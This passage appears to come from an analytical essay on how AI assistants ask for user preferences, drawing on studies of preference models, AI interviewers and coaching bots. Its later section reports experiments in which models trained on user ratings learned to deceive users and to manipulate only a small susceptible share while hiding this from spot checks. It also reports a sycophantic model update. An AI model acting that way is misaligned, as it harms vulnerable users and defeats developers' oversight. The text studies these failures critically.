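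Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short drives. Under one preference model, people favour the drive with the higher partial return, meaning the one that earned more points. Under another, they favour the drive with less regret, meaning the one that came closer to the best possible driving.

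These models can disagree completely. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Drive A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a return of −1. The destination is now nine moves away, so the best total it can still reach is −1 + 41 = 40, and its regret is 4. Drive B goes three moves in the right direction, for a return of −3 and a regret of 0. The two models predict the chance that someone prefers A as follows:

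partial return: 1 / (1 + e^(−(−1 − (−3)))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 88%

regret: 1 / (1 + e^(−(0 − 4))) = 1 / (1 + e^4) ≈ 2%

A person who understands the game perfectly could choose either drive, depending on what she takes "prefer" to mean.

In the largest experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people each drive's partial return, showed 43 people its regret, and showed 42 people neither. They didn't tell anyone to use the figures, but people's choices moved significantly towards whichever one they saw. Teaching people to choose by partial return or by regret also worked, with ten people in each group. When the researchers switched to a different game, only the training on partial return still shifted people's choices. Regret is harder to calculate, and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating.

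Changing only the question had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return, while asking which reflected better decision-making made little difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question designed to encourage a third way of choosing significantly moved people towards regret instead. These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that researchers can't be sure how a question will affect choices, even when they word it carefully.

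An assistant's wording could have similar effects. The traveller might say "the old quarter" when asked "Where would you most enjoy your first evening?" and "the riverside" when asked "Where would it be most sensible to stay?" Neither answer is empty, but they answer different questions, and the assistant could be wrong to record either as her overall preference. Asking again with the same wording wouldn't reveal the mistake. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and her answers will reflect a real preference, though not about what the researchers meant.

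Participants in the game could also answer "can't tell", but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded those replies from the analysis, so their results cover only people who took a side. Researchers could use the same design to test whether displaying a figure or rewording the question makes people less likely to say "can't tell", and whether the extra answers fit the values participants had learned.

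### AI interviewers and fixed questionnaires

AI interviewers are closer to a trip planner, because they ask follow-up questions about what a person has just said. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) compared them with fixed questions in a randomized trial of 1,800 Americans. One group answered a standard web survey. In a second group, a chatbot sorted each person's free-text answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. In a third, it asked people to elaborate or to make their answer more relevant. The chatbot could ask only one follow-up per question.

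People nearly always accepted the chatbot's category. The table shows how often they did, and how often most of the human coders agreed with the chatbot on a sample of 100 answers to each question.

| Question | Respondents accepted the category | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| View of the economy | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
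| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence. Some of it could instead arise because people know what they meant better than a coder does. But respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, whereas the coders thought it applied to 10–40% of answers, which is a second sign of acquiescence. If the traveller says "somewhere nice, I suppose" and the assistant asks "So you'd like to be central?", she may well say yes to a category that doesn't fit.

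Asking people to elaborate worked better. Coders who didn't know which group an answer came from found that people gave more specific answers and explained their opinions more often. But the chatbot followed up on 96–99% of answers, so it was hardly selecting the ones that needed more detail. Measures of word use also suggest that the added text didn't systematically introduce new ideas.

The average interview took six minutes with elaboration questions and three minutes with the standard survey. About 7% of people who started the standard survey abandoned it (43 people), compared with about 13% in one of the chatbot groups (88 people). In their summary, Barari and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the group that confirmed categories, but in their analysis of individual questions they find extra dropout only from elaboration, where the first follow-up raised it by 2 to 3 points. People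 who finished rated the experience only slightly worse, but those who disliked it most had probably left.

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had people in Germany discuss migration with an AI interviewer and then fill in a standard questionnaire on the same subject. Most of those who finished felt the interview captured their views much better than the questionnaire. But many said they would prefer a questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typed replies got shorter after about ten exchanges, which suggests people were getting tired.

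The interviews revealed differences that the questionnaire missed. Supporters of the German parties SPD and FDP gave fairly similar answers when asked whether immigration should be easier or harder. But in the interviews, social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said about migration, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. An assistant could learn as much from a traveller's reasons for choosing a neighbourhood, as long as she isn't making them up to justify an answer she has already given.

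This study can't show whether the interviews also changed people's opinions. The researchers varied the interviewer's instructions and whether people spoke, typed or chose between the two, but everyone took the interview before the questionnaire. If half of them had filled in the questionnaire first, comparing the two halves would have shown whether ten minutes of neutral questions affects later answers. The sample also shrank from 1,039 people to 571, because the researchers couldn't match the records of about a quarter and others didn't finish, mostly those who had to use voice.

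More capable models may not ask fewer questions. In preliminary tests, Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 without rewriting their instructions, but GPT-5 asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so they switched back. Length also affects how people rate an interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who completed a short survey rated the experience more highly than those who completed a long one, although both surveys used the same technology.

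In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the biggest comparison of AI interviewers, testing five of them on 450 people and three subjects: weight management, Asian American identity, and the use of AI at work. When they read the conversations that people had rated worst, the most common fault was repetition. One interviewer tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a sufficient answer. A participant told it that this was "the sixth time you've asked me the same question" and that the answer was still no.

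That "no" was a good answer, but it lacked the detail the interviewer was looking for. An assistant that treats "I don't care" as an incomplete answer could do the same. The interviewer that collected the most relevant material also asked many follow-ups, but it tied each one to something the person had just said and moved on after covering a topic.

Ivey and colleagues also used a language model to count leading questions. Interviewers that asked more of these in simulated interviews also tended to ask more in interviews with people, so a developer could catch this habit before release. The count doesn't measure how many answers the leading questions changed. None of the study's 12 measures counts no-opinion replies, and neither do Barari and colleagues' criteria for a good answer. An accurate "I don't know" would presumably score poorly on their specificity criterion.

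### Leaving instead of saying "don't know"

In Ivey and colleagues' study, real people were less open about their discomfort than simulated participants. Simulated participants who didn't want to discuss a topic such as discrimination generally said so, and the interviewer changed the subject. Real people more often complained only in the survey afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing. The researchers had also given them a button that reported a question and made the interviewer change its approach. A trip planner could offer something similar, so that a traveller could drop a subject without inventing a preference or explaining herself.

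Many people simply end the conversation. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five AI coaches about sleep, fitness and everyday habits. Two coaches mainly asked questions before recommending anything. Two were "facilitative", guiding people towards their own solutions and making suggestions along the way. The fifth gave advice from the start.

The researchers counted how often a conversation had a forced ending instead of a natural one. This happened with 18 of the 31 people (58%) for one questioning coach and 22 (71%) for the other, compared with 5 (16%) and 6 (19%) for the facilitative coaches and 8 (26%) for the coach that gave advice. One participant complained that a coach "deviated from the original topic and I had to bring it back".

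The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the questioning coaches, because only the facilitative ones had a component that detected when a conversation had reached a reasonable conclusion. This can't fully explain the difference, since the advice-giving coach also lacked the component and had far fewer forced endings. Still, someone who gets advice in the first reply has a natural place to stop. The experiment is good evidence that people tire of an assistant that keeps asking questions and gives little back, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

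It also doesn't show how many people left because they had no answer to give. If some did, a count of "I don't know" replies would be misleading. Suppose an assistant asks 100 travellers where they want to stay, and 60 name a neighbourhood while 40 say they don't know. A second assistant asks more insistently. Again 60 name a neighbourhood, but only 20 say they don't know, because the other 20 close the window. The share of replies that are "I don't know" has fallen from 40% to 25%, but no more people have named a neighbourhood. Developers can avoid this mistake by dividing the number of people who gave an answer by the number who saw the question, which is 60% for both assistants.

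People can also avoid a question without leaving the conversation. *Having Lunch Now* reports that people ignored some messages from PITCH, an assistant that started conversations about their plans, and sidestepped some of its questions. When PITCH asked whether one person had kept to their schedule, they replied that they were going to take a nap. Another person said they were in the middle of a class and couldn't talk.

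In early tests, PITCH sometimes dragged conversations out with repeated follow-ups, so the researchers limited its messages to 30 words and added a second agent to monitor the length. They still found it rigid and too quick to take its turn. It did better when it adapted. When one participant said that a suggestion didn't fit their schedule, PITCH proposed an alternative, which they agreed to try. The 12 participants were graduate students paid $50 to take part, so other users might be less patient.

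### Training on users' approval

Companies already use signals from real users to train assistants. Meta, for example, trained a chatbot to attract heart reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

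OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But the episode shows that a company can look at users' approval and miss a problem that becomes obvious soon after release.

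An earlier experiment suggests that the problem could be much harder to see if it affected only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more information as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by mentioning the weather.

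In another setting, users described harmful urges to an AI therapist. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users gullible or overdependent and had them reward the therapist for encouraging the urge, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges and behave properly with everyone else, because this earned more reward than treating all users the same.

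A penalty on no-opinion replies could encourage the same kind of sorting. Confident travellers might object to a pushy suggestion, while hesitant ones might just say "sure". An assistant that could tell them apart would get the most reward by explaining the neighbourhoods to confident travellers and pressuring hesitant ones. If the assistant pressured users in 2% of conversations, a developer who read 100 at random would have a 13% chance of seeing no examples. The developer would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognize it as pressure.

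Williams and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking experiment, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. By analogy, a developer who filtered out "I need a choice before I can continue" might end up with an assistant that gets the same answer by giving a one-sided description.

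These experiments show that training can find such strategies when they are rewarded, but not how often real people would reward them. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They argue, plausibly, that a small minority of such users would be enough for training to find these strategies. The experiments don't establish whether many travellers reward an assistant for pressing them.

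### What a company could publish

None of these accounts describes a deployed assistant that developers rewarded for getting fewer no-opinion replies. PPP is a research system, Meta's experiment used hearts, and OpenAI's update used thumbs. A company could train a product on such a reward without announcing it, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

Without a public case, the experiments can establish only parts of the argument. The Cornell results suggest that a suggestion can change people's answers without their noticing, but the researchers wrote the slanted suggestions themselves, so the results don't show that training would produce such suggestions. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce manipulation, but their users were simulated. The coaching study gives reason to expect that some people will leave when an assistant asks too much. None of these studies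 can be used to estimate how many converted answers would be empty.

A company with such an assistant could measure it directly by giving a random share of users a version trained without the penalty. It would compare how many people in each group said they didn't know, how many left, and how many later changed or cancelled what the assistant had booked. If 10% of travellers normally change their hotel and the penalty raises this to 12%, the company would need about 3,800 travellers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than most laboratory studies can recruit, but a widely used product would have enough users.
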